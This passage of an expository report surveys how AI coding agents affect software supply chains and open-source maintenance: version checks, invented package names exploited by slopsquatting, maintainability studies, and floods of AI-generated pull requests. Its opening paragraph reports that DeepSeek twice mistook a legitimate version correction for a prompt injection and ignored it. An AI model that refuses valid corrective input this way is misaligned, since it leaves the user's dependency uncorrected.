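Their remedy, YUL, checks every version that an agent declares against the registry before the change is written to disk. If the version is out of date, YUL blocks the change and sends back the current version number. This corrected 39 of 42 outdated runs for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. In the other two DeepSeek runs, the model treated the message as a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. Always taking the newest release is also risky, because an attacker's release is the newest when it comes out.

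### Package names that models invent

A language model may also name a package that has never existed. Attackers can then register the name, upload malicious code and wait for someone to install it, a method known as slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript tasks. Some prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of widely used packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages the task and the resulting code would need. They then checked each name against the full package lists of PyPI and npm.

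The 576,000 code samples contained 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. To test whether the errors were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Recurring names are more useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking the model the same questions as other users.

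Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models, but none of the five beat the 3.59% rate of the best model of 2024. All five had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could catch users of several companies' models.

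Attackers do not seem to have rushed to register the package names that models invent. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, but others may have been harmless, since researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

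These rates apply to models that answer from memory. A coding agent that tries to install an unregistered package gets an error and can correct itself, so agents probably leave far fewer invented names in finished code. Reference material also helps. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, and 11.5% when they were given relevant information to consult.

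Once an attacker has registered the name, the package exists, so neither an error message nor a check such as YUL's helps. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer were already on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. If Chen merged a change that made templates depend on a malicious package registered under an invented name, the attacker would reach templates, the mailer, Ana's application and the invoicing package at once.

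### Writing the function instead of importing it

Coding agents can also eliminate dependencies. In the YUL experiment, Claude Opus declared no dependencies in 34 of 180 runs. Of these, 21 were among the 30 npm runs, where the task was often small enough to complete without a package.

Agents can replace larger packages too. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a team that considered several existing document converters but had Claude write a new one instead. In an hour, Claude wrote a 1,400-line converter and 1,500 lines of tests. The converter worked on the team's test documents at the first attempt. *Agentic Dependency Transformations* (2026) uses its title phrase for any change in which an agent removes the need for a package. The agent might write a replacement, use the language's built-in library, copy the package's source code into the project, or drop the feature.

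People copied code into their projects long before coding agents existed. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites research showing that copying is far more common than most people assume, and notes that Google keeps copies of all its outside code in its own repository. A project with its own copy still has the code if the original is removed, as left-pad was, and a hijacked release of the original can't get in.

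Copying a package's code instead of depending on it can leave faults unrepaired. Suppose an agent copies pad's code into invoices and removes the dependency. Pad's reach falls from five packages to four, although invoices still contains the copied code. Then somebody discovers that pad mishandles negative numbers, and Dana publishes a repair. Timezones and everything above it can receive the repair with the next update. Invoices keeps the fault, and its maintainer gets no alert because the package no longer lists pad as a dependency. Network studies usually miss such copies too. Decan and colleagues, for example, counted only declared dependencies.

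If the agent writes a new function instead of copying one, it may avoid the old fault but introduce another. Only one project then uses the function, so fewer people can notice the problem and no shared maintainer can fix it for everyone. Many projects might also ask the same model for the same function and get the same mistake, with no arrows on the graph connecting them. The 104 shared package names show that even models from different companies can make identical errors, but they don't show that whole functions go wrong as often as names do.

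Keeping track of copied code is a partial solution. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* presents zerodep, a collection of AI-assisted replacements for Python packages. Each module has a version number and tests that compare its behavior with a reference. A project that records which version it copied can later find out whether a repair exists, but only if someone checks.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the package. Replacing forty lines from an abandoned npm utility loses very little, because the utility was unlikely to be repaired anyway. Code that checks digital signatures is a poor candidate for replacement, and the benchmark that Singla and colleagues propose would fail an agent for writing its own. Time-zone code is also a poor candidate, because governments change their clock rules and a maintained package can deliver each change to everyone who depends on it. If Ana's agent had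 copied the time-zone package into her application, bookings would go wrong again after the next rule change, and she would have to find out why herself.

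## Does AI-written code cost more to maintain?

AI-written code seems to add to maintenance costs, mainly because there is more code to maintain. The evidence is mixed on whether it is worse line for line.

People who call AI-written code expensive to maintain may mean that each change contains more defects, that the defects last longer, or that there are many more changes. If each AI-written change to Ana's booking application is worse than a person's, she should check those changes more closely. If the changes are just as good but there are twice as many, closer checks will not be enough, and she needs fewer changes or cheaper repairs.

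| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| More defects per change | Defect counts for AI-written and human changes of similar size and purpose |
| Defects last longer | Time from introduction to repair for both kinds of code, in the same projects |
| More code | Output and defects before and after a project adopts AI, compared with similar projects that did not |

### Defects in each change

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted the problems that AI-written commits introduce. They searched GitHub for commits with AI markers and kept repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and source code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. This left 6,699 repositories and 29 tools. They then limited the study to the five most common tools and removed whatever they could not analyze, which left 6,299 repositories with 302,579 AI-written commits.

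Liu and colleagues ran static analysis, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it, on the files each commit changed, just before and just after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. Suppose Ben's agent adds a function above an old unused variable, which moves the variable down the file. The method matches the warning about the variable to the earlier one, so it isn't counted as an issue the agent introduced.

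They found 484,366 introduced issues:

| Kind | Issues | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every error and ignoring it |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that does not exist |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path from unchecked input |

A code smell makes code harder to understand or change but does not necessarily stop it from working. All three kinds count as technical debt, meaning shortcuts and defects that add work to later changes.

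Overall, 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The rate ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though developers may use these tools for different tasks. The affected commits averaged more than 17 issues each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues and found that about 14% were false alarms.

AI-written commits also removed existing issues, including 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed.

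The study has no human baseline because Liu and colleagues did not think they could build a reliable one, since commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. The study's figures show what kinds of debt labelled AI commits add, which helps a reviewer decide what to check, but not whether people would have added less. The 9.1% rate for labelled AI commits would be good if 15% of comparable human commits introduced an issue, but bad if only 5% did.

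Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-generated code with human-written code. They searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They then matched that code with human-written code of similar length, in the same language and repository, from before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units, and for 7,471 whole files.

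The AI-written and human-written code had very similar structures. CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. In the AI-written code, 14% of lines were duplicated, compared with 28% in the human code.

These results are evidence against the claim that AI-written changes contain more defects, at least for code that developers label as AI-generated. Developers who write "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may check it more carefully. The results varied by language, and in C, for example, the AI-written code had more alerts than the human code.

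### How long the defects last

Liu and colleagues also searched the latest version of each repository for the issues that AI-written commits had introduced. Because line numbers change, they matched issues by warning type and surrounding code. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. In Stirling-PDF, a PDF editor, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, a call that used an undefined variable lasted 42 days.

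Developers did not deliberately fix all of the other 77.3%. Some issues may have disappeared when someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason. The researchers also searched every branch of each repository, so they may have counted an issue as gone when the project had never merged the code.

Older issues were about as likely to remain as recent ones. Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers fix an issue early or tend to leave it alone, since steady work through the backlog should leave fewer old issues. However, the age groups also contain different projects and tools.

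The 22.7% figure does not show that AI-introduced defects last longer than other defects, because there is no comparable figure for human-written code. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found code smells written by people also stayed in projects for a long time.

Several other studies compare AI-written and human code over time, but they mostly track lines of code rather than defects. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 repositories to see when they were changed or deleted. Counting each pull request equally, it found a hazard ratio of 0.83 for agents' lines compared with human lines in the same repository. This means that if 100 of every 10,000 untouched human lines were changed or deleted in a week, about 83 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines would be.

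Developers change code for reasons other than fixing defects. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) collected 35,361 code comments that mentioned AI. They discarded about 7,700 as false positives, such as comments crediting a programmer named Claude. For each remaining comment, they looked for the first later commit that changed the code beside it. Of the 8,717 such commits they could group by topic, 32% added or extended features, 17% tidied the code and 15% fixed bugs.

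Most later work on this code was therefore not bug fixing. But the study does not compare it with human-written code either, and almost two thirds of the repositories had no stars, so the sample probably includes few packages that other software depends on.

Studies of fixes are less favorable to AI-written code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller tracked lines of code in 182 repositories. People changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but changed them to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. The agent that wrote the pull request also made about 70% of those fixes.

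In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), Sawada and colleagues found that files created by agents were changed less often than files created by people, and that people made about 83% of the changes to the agent-created files. They could not rule out that people left these files alone because the code was unused or hard to understand.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis from their earlier study, *Will It Survive?*, in 88 different ways to test how much such results depend on the method. One choice they varied was whether to include third-party code copied into a repository and files generated by other tools. Such files, which projects often replace all at once, made up 34% of the human lines but less than 4% of the agents' lines. When they were included, 50% of human lines later changed,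 rather than 30%, which made agents' code look much more durable by comparison.

Another choice was how to calculate the uncertainty. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed its lines changing sooner than human ones. Those comparisons treated every line as independent evidence, but a single decision can change hundreds of lines in one commit. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

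Almost no version of the analysis showed that code from Copilot and other tools that developers supervise more closely changed sooner than human code. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that such code is disposable. It is less clear whether the code needs more fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they decided which commits were fixes.

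Mao and colleagues found that AI-written and human code differed little after a week. After 30 and 90 days, the AI-written code had received more changes from more people and was slightly more likely to have needed a fix. A small part of the code accounted for most of this extra work. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human code came only from periods when the project's size was fairly steady. The AI-written code could come from busier periods, when any code is likely to change more.

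### More code, and more complicated code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on volume. It compares 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar repositories that had no Cursor configuration file. A repository counted as an adopter from the month when someone added such a file.

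The study used difference-in-differences, which removes the general trend from the change in the adopters. If a project's warnings rise by 50% after it adopts Cursor, while those of similar projects rise by 15% over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor is an increase of about 30%, since 1.50 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30.

| Measure | Average effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
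| Commits per month | No clear effect |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | No clear effect |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow. It covers the whole codebase, so it tends to rise as a project grows.

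He and colleagues therefore used a second model with stronger controls for codebase size. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests that adopters had more warnings because they had more code. Complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. This is much less than the 42% in the first analysis, but it is evidence that the code itself was somewhat harder to follow.

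More debt also seemed to slow projects. In the second model, doubling a project's complexity reduced the number of lines it added later by 64.5%. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain from Cursor, and the average rise was far smaller. He and colleagues think many developers may have become frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. The loss of speed therefore does not directly measure maintenance costs.

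Most of these projects were small, and half had three contributors or fewer. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with normal practice at the time rather than with AI-free programming.

### When someone else has to change the code

Code can pass static analysis and still be difficult to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this difficulty directly with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. First, 76 developers, about half of them using AI assistants, added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes. Then 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

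The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either. In the first part of the experiment, the median time was about 31% shorter with AI. The assistants therefore seemed to save time without making the next developer's work noticeably harder.

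Code can score well on quality and still add to the maintenance burden, as one result shows. The two AI users who added the most code also scored highest on a measure of code health. One of them added 10,788 lines for a feature that took the median AI user 123. About 90% of the extra material was comments, tests and a large styling library, but someone would still have to maintain it.

The experiment covered one small application and one round of changes, so it cannot show what happens after years of AI-assisted work. About two thirds of the developers assigned to each part did not submit a valid solution.

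Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a similar test in which agents did the later work. They removed the contents of certain functions from existing programs and had an agent write them again. They kept the new version only if it passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once from the agent-written version and once from the human original.

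The researchers tested four models on four sets of tasks. Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and as well or better in the other four. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7, an open model, which solved 45.2% of one set when it built on human code and 32.0% when it built on agent code. The largest gain, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was one extra task out of 16.

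Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors predicted the failures better than standard measures of complexity, which generally did not explain them. For example, the original date function might stop with an error when it receives 31 February, while the agent's version returns an empty value. Both may pass the old tests, but a later feature that relies on the error will work only with the original.

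The benchmark may favor human code somewhat, because the models could have seen the original projects during training and the tests came from the human version of each program. The results also do not show that a person would have the same difficulty.

Some maintenance problems are earlier mistakes that nobody caught. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tries to separate such mistakes from code that works but is awkward to extend. In one of its examples, an agent got the first task wrong and then failed the second because it reused its faulty logic. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. Better tests after the first task would have prevented the second failure.

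### Which models the evidence covers

These studies cover several generations of tools, from chat assistants to agents that can make a whole change themselves.

| Study | Period of the data | Tools or models |
|---|---|---|
| Al Mujahid and colleagues | December 2022 to March 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and others |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to August 2025 | Cursor, with various models |
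| Borg and colleagues | Late 2024 | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor |
| Rahman and colleagues | Pull requests up to August 2025, followed to December | Copilot, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Devin |
| Mao and colleagues | Up to December 2025 | Mostly ChatGPT |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to March 2026 | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Devin |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Several agents, counted together |
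| Patel and colleagues | Published June 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |

Agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled between March and September 2026, so these studies may miss most of the agent-written code that now exists. Newer models may make fewer mistakes per change, but developers may also give them larger tasks and read less of the resulting code, so maintenance costs may not fall.

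The newest code has also had the least time to show problems. Almost half of the commits that Liu and colleagues tracked were less than three months old.

### How unfixed issues build up

A project's maintenance burden depends on how many issues it fixes as well as how many it introduces. If it starts with none,

unfixed issues = months × (new issues per month − issues fixed per month).

Suppose the calendar package that Ana uses gains 100 issues a month. Its maintainers fix 75 and never fix the other 25, a share close to the 22.7% that Liu and colleagues found still present. After a year, the package has 12 × 25 = 300 unfixed issues.

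The maintainers then start using coding agents and produce twice as many changes. Each change is exactly as good as before, so the package now gains 200 issues a month. What happens next depends on repairs:

| Situation | New per month | Fixed per month | Left per month | Unfixed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 75 | 25 | 300 |
| Output doubles, and so do repairs | 200 | 150 | 50 | 600 |
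| Output doubles, repairs stay the same | 200 | 75 | 125 | 1,500 |
| Output doubles, and AI makes repairs cheaper | 200 | 180 | 20 | 240 |

If repairs double along with output, the number of unfixed issues doubles. If the maintainers have no extra time for repairs, the number becomes five times as large, even though the quality of each change has not fallen. They might not notice the increase if they look only at issues per thousand lines, because the codebase is growing too. These figures leave out the time spent reviewing changes before merging them.

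Repairs that take less work can more than make up for the extra output. To finish the year with no more than the original 300 unfixed issues, the maintainers must fix at least 175 of the 200 new ones each month. An agent that handles the simple cases could make this possible, and one that rewrites the whole package might clear years of old issues at once while introducing some new ones.

Repairs can introduce new issues too. If every ten repairs add one, the 180 monthly repairs in the last row add 18 issues. The package then gains 38 unfixed issues a month and has 456 after a year, more than before the maintainers started using agents.

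The risk probably depends on what needs repair. In the data from Liu and colleagues, AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more security issues than they removed. Many of those commits were not repairs, so they are only a rough guide to how well AI repairs code. Still, the calendar's maintainers would have more reason to let an agent remove unused variables than to let it rewrite the code that checks passwords.

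## Can maintainers still review what they are sent?

Maintainers of some of the busiest projects can no longer review what they are sent as carefully as they used to. They now close many pull requests after a glance and limit how many an outsider can have open. It is less clear how widespread the problem is, because most of the evidence comes from popular projects and voluntary surveys.

### How a backlog grows

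A coding agent can write a change in minutes, but the reviewer still has to find out what problem the change is meant to solve, whether it solves it and what else it affects. This may take longer than it does for human code. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated (cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026).

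Pull requests that await a decision form a queue:

open next week = open now + new arrivals − decisions made.

Suppose Ana has 40 open pull requests, each takes an hour to review whether she merges or rejects it, and she has five hours a week. If five new ones arrive each week, the backlog stays at 40, and a pull request that joins the back of the queue waits eight weeks. If eight arrive each week, the backlog grows by three a week, so after ten weeks it reaches 70 and the wait is 14 weeks. If she then uses a free weekend to review an extra 30 but eight keep arriving each week, the backlog is back at 70 ten weeks later.

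Ana can handle more changes in her five hours by spotting weak ones early. If three of the week's eight changes are bad enough to close after ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes five and a half hours instead of eight, and she almost keeps up. But she will sometimes close a good change by mistake, and the method fails when bad changes look good.

### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is a query engine that other data systems use to search and combine their data. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that it had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The backlog could have grown even if reviewers were making more decisions than ever, because new pull requests could still have arrived faster than reviewers closed them.

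The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking.

Like LLVM's maintainers, Lamb used to take the effort behind a newcomer's change as a sign of commitment and review the change properly. Lamb's earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), explains why this stopped working. Submitters often replied to review comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI output, so neither side learned much. Meanwhile, long-standing contributors often waited weeks for a review, and larger projects, such as better planning of how to combine tables, moved more slowly than Lamb wanted.

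DataFusion's maintainers changed their process in several ways:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- The project's AI policy tells agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it sooner.
- A script labels authors who send many pull requests with apparently little effort. Maintainers close their changes when they ignore review comments or paste in an agent's replies.
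- Automated tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance instead of the project's.

The last change had the clearest effect. Before it, tests had waited more than seven hours to start on the worst days. Afterwards, the time to run them fell back to minutes. The backlog was still growing on 1 December, because the cap limits each account's open pull requests but not the number of accounts. The cap may have slowed that growth, but measuring by how much would require a similar project that made no changes.

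### How much of it is slop?

Raskin and colleagues found their 1,786 slop pull requests by searching 10,000 popular, mature repositories for titles and labels that maintainers use to mark AI slop. They then checked the matches by hand and removed 173 that meant something else.

Maintainers flagged at most a few pull requests a month until mid-2025. The monthly number reached 50 in October 2025, fell back, and then climbed from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. It stayed above 320 in June and July, the last two months of data. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and half of those had fewer than five.

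Projects merged 11 of the flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a merge rate of about 85% in a study of 291 projects from before AI coding tools. The gap is unsurprising because maintainers flag changes they mean to reject. Contributors disclosed AI use when submitting 14% of the pull requests, and disclosed it in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

The flagged changes were mostly small, with a median of 33 added lines. Projects closed half of the ones they rejected within about six hours. Pull requests closed that quickly add little to the backlog, although somebody still has to look at them. Long backlogs probably consist mainly of changes that nobody has flagged, including plausible ones that take an hour to read.

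The count of 76 repositories is a minimum, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop".

A survey of 234 contributors and maintainers gives a much higher estimate. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, published by Linux Foundation Research in October 2026, respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that only 111 people gave this estimate and that the survey recruited respondents through the Linux Foundation's newsletters and its partners' channels. People who have had trouble with AI contributions may have been more willing to answer.

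Among maintainers of the larger projects, 69% reported more contributions and 64% said reviews took longer. Burnout was their most common concern, cited by 63%. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, notes that these maintainers also reported the most slop and the fastest growth in submissions.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used pull requests from 294 widely used repositories in 2023 and 2024 to predict how many there would have been in 2025 if nothing had changed. The actual number was 6.8% higher, about 520 extra pull requests a week across the whole sample. People who contributed repeatedly to the same repository sent roughly 497 of those 520, so one-time contributors weren't the main source of the additional work in 2025.

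The method has no comparison group, so it attributes everything unusual about 2025 to AI. The data also end before the sharp rise that Raskin and colleagues found in 2026.

### Are people leaving?

*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) studied 11,097 GitHub repositories between January 2023 and May 2026 and found no significant change in the number of human contributors after a project adopted a coding agent. A loss of contributors would have left projects with fewer reviewers as well as more to review. The paper did find a significant fall in what it calls human contributor density.

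Density is the human share of participation, so it can fall even if nobody leaves. Suppose people open 80 pull requests a month in a project, and agents then add 20. People still open 80, but their share drops from 100% to 80%.

| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting an agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of human contributors | +0.014 | 0.224 |
| Human contributor density | −0.019 | 0.002 |
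| Newcomers' share of participation | −3.7 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Depth of review | +5.3% | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if adoption had no effect. Chance alone could easily produce the first result but not the others.

The study uses difference-in-differences, like the Cursor study by He and colleagues, but with projects that adopted agents at different times. Its estimator avoids comparing later adopters with earlier ones, because adoption may already have changed the earlier group. The design can support a causal claim if, without agents, the adopters would have developed like the other projects. A project that adopted an agent because it was about to expand would violate that assumption.

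Even a sound causal estimate would answer only part of the question, because it covers only projects that adopted an agent themselves. Outsiders can send agent-written pull requests to any project, and the comparison projects were probably receiving them too. Density also falls almost automatically when agents add pull requests, so the fall is weak evidence of harm. The increase in review depth is more relevant to maintainers, because it suggests that adoption moves some work from writing code to checking it.

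Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, studied 603 projects that adopted agents and found no significant decline in the number of newcomers or in how many stayed. This is compatible with newcomers' falling share if about as many newcomers arrive as before while other activity grows. A project would then have a similar number of future reviewers, with more for them to review.

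### Vulnerability reports

Projects also have to check reports of security flaws, which they can't safely leave in a queue for months. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty for six years, paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. Afroz and colleagues describe how AI-generated reports reduced the proportion of valid ones from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

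By April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project no longer received AI slop in its security reports. Zorz quotes him as describing "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all made with the help of AI. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send guesses, but AI tools were also improving. Curl's experience alone doesn't show which mattered more.

This is clearly better for people who use curl, but a valid report can be more work for its maintainers than a false one. They can close a false report once they have shown it is false, but a valid one requires a fix, tests, a new release and an announcement. The work also continues downstream, according to a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery and summarized in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). If a flaw is found in the time-zone package, the packages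 that depend on it may each need a patch and a new release in turn before Ana's application is safe.

Other projects report the same pressure. In the blog post *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) describes far more vulnerability reports than ever before, often with an AI-written fix attached. Neil suspects that many senders want an impressive GitHub profile to show employers. According to Afroz and colleagues, the Linux kernel now directs duplicate AI-generated reports away from its private security list. Duplicates are likely when many people run similar tools on the same code, and each one takes time to recognize even when the flaw is real.

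### Rules and limits

Many popular projects have no written rules about AI contributions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 118 AI policies.

| What the policy says | Number of policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permits them without encouraging them | 32 | 27% |
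| Discourages or bans them | 26 | 22% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a human to take part and take responsibility | 88 | 74% |

The last two rows overlap with the first three. Even projects that welcome AI usually want a person to understand the change. Immich, a photo manager, asks people not to send pull requests generated by a language model because they tend to need a lot of back-and-forth. ClickHouse, a database, doesn't ask contributors to disclose AI use because it treats AI as an ordinary tool, like a keyboard. Many policies are vague about when a contributor must mention AI, using terms such as "significant" or "meaningful" that people could interpret differently.

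A policy also depends on contributors reading it and telling the truth. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors said they never mention their use of AI, and 26% of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions. Some projects have therefore moved from asking for disclosure to restricting who may contribute. Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring disclosure in August 2025. Five months later it restricted AI-generated changes to maintainers and to issues they had already accepted. RedMonk reports that the drawing tool tldraw now automatically closes every pull request from outside contributors.

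In February 2026, GitHub began to let maintainers turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the project's code. Since June, maintainers have also been able to cap how many pull requests each person without write access can have open. DataFusion's limit of three is one such cap.

A cap on submissions per contributor reduces the number that arrive without anyone having to judge the code. If Ben's agent has found ten possible faults in Ana's application and the limit is three, Ben has to choose the ones he cares about. Ana also learns something from his choice, since he is more likely to pick a fault that broke his club's website than a spelling mistake in a comment.

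### Do the limits shut out newcomers?

Rules based on who sends a contribution could keep future maintainers from getting started. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, to earlier contributors, to changes that other contributors have approved, and to GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. A beginner may meet only the first of these criteria. Lamb admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, but expects motivated people to find a way.

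People who contributed only once were already having less success in 2025. Afroz and colleagues estimate that projects merged 18% fewer of these contributors' pull requests than past trends predicted, or roughly two fifths instead of half. The changes may have been worse, maintainers may have become stricter, or both. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason for rejecting or flagging 82 pull requests. One project's bot treats a new GitHub account as one of several grounds for suspicion.

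But reviewing everyone equally also shuts people out when maintainers don't have enough time. At DataFusion, newcomers' pull requests delayed reviews for people who had contributed for years. If those people leave, the project loses existing reviewers.

Some rules harm newcomers more than others. A cap of three hardly affects someone with one careful change. A minimum account age affects every beginner, however good the change. Requiring an existing member to vouch for newcomers falls in between, because a beginner can meet the requirement by talking to people first. A project that needs new maintainers has good reason to try a cap before rejecting new accounts.

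Maintainers can also apply the same checks to every change, whoever sent it. Raskin and colleagues recorded 76 pull requests that duplicated another and 42 cases where the program failed to build. Software can detect many such problems before a person looks. Other common objections need judgement, including that the change made no sense to the maintainer (122 cases) or seemed pointless (92). In 117 cases the only objection was that the change looked AI-generated, and a maintainer could easily reject a beginner's own work for the same reason.

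Open-source developers seem to prefer checks on the code to checks on the person. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 of them which measures their projects were likely to adopt:

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests before review | 73% |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | 71% |
| Asking contributors to show that they understand the change | 67% |
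| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Flagging by account age, size of change or unusual activity | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member | 39% |

Stricter tests can remove broken changes from the queue, but a person still has to decide whether the project wants the ones that work. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to judge 296 AI-generated pull requests for a well-known coding benchmark. The maintainers found that many of those that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge.

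Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that filtering submissions by sender also offers little protection against an attacker who already has a trusted account. These filters reduce the volume of submissions, which is a separate problem.

### When AI contributions help

Some maintainers say AI has improved the contributions they receive. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of its pull requests. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) that the early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the project hid symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, AI fixes have mostly landed "in the right ballpark". Users who once sent only a bug report now often send a detailed fix, and even an imperfect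 fix shows where somebody had a real problem.

Before going through one of these patches line by line, de Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and they often find design faults that would take hours to trace by hand. If a contributor disappears, he may finish the fix himself. With this approach, the contributor's effort no longer matters, but the maintainer must know the library thoroughly and be willing to pay for the models.

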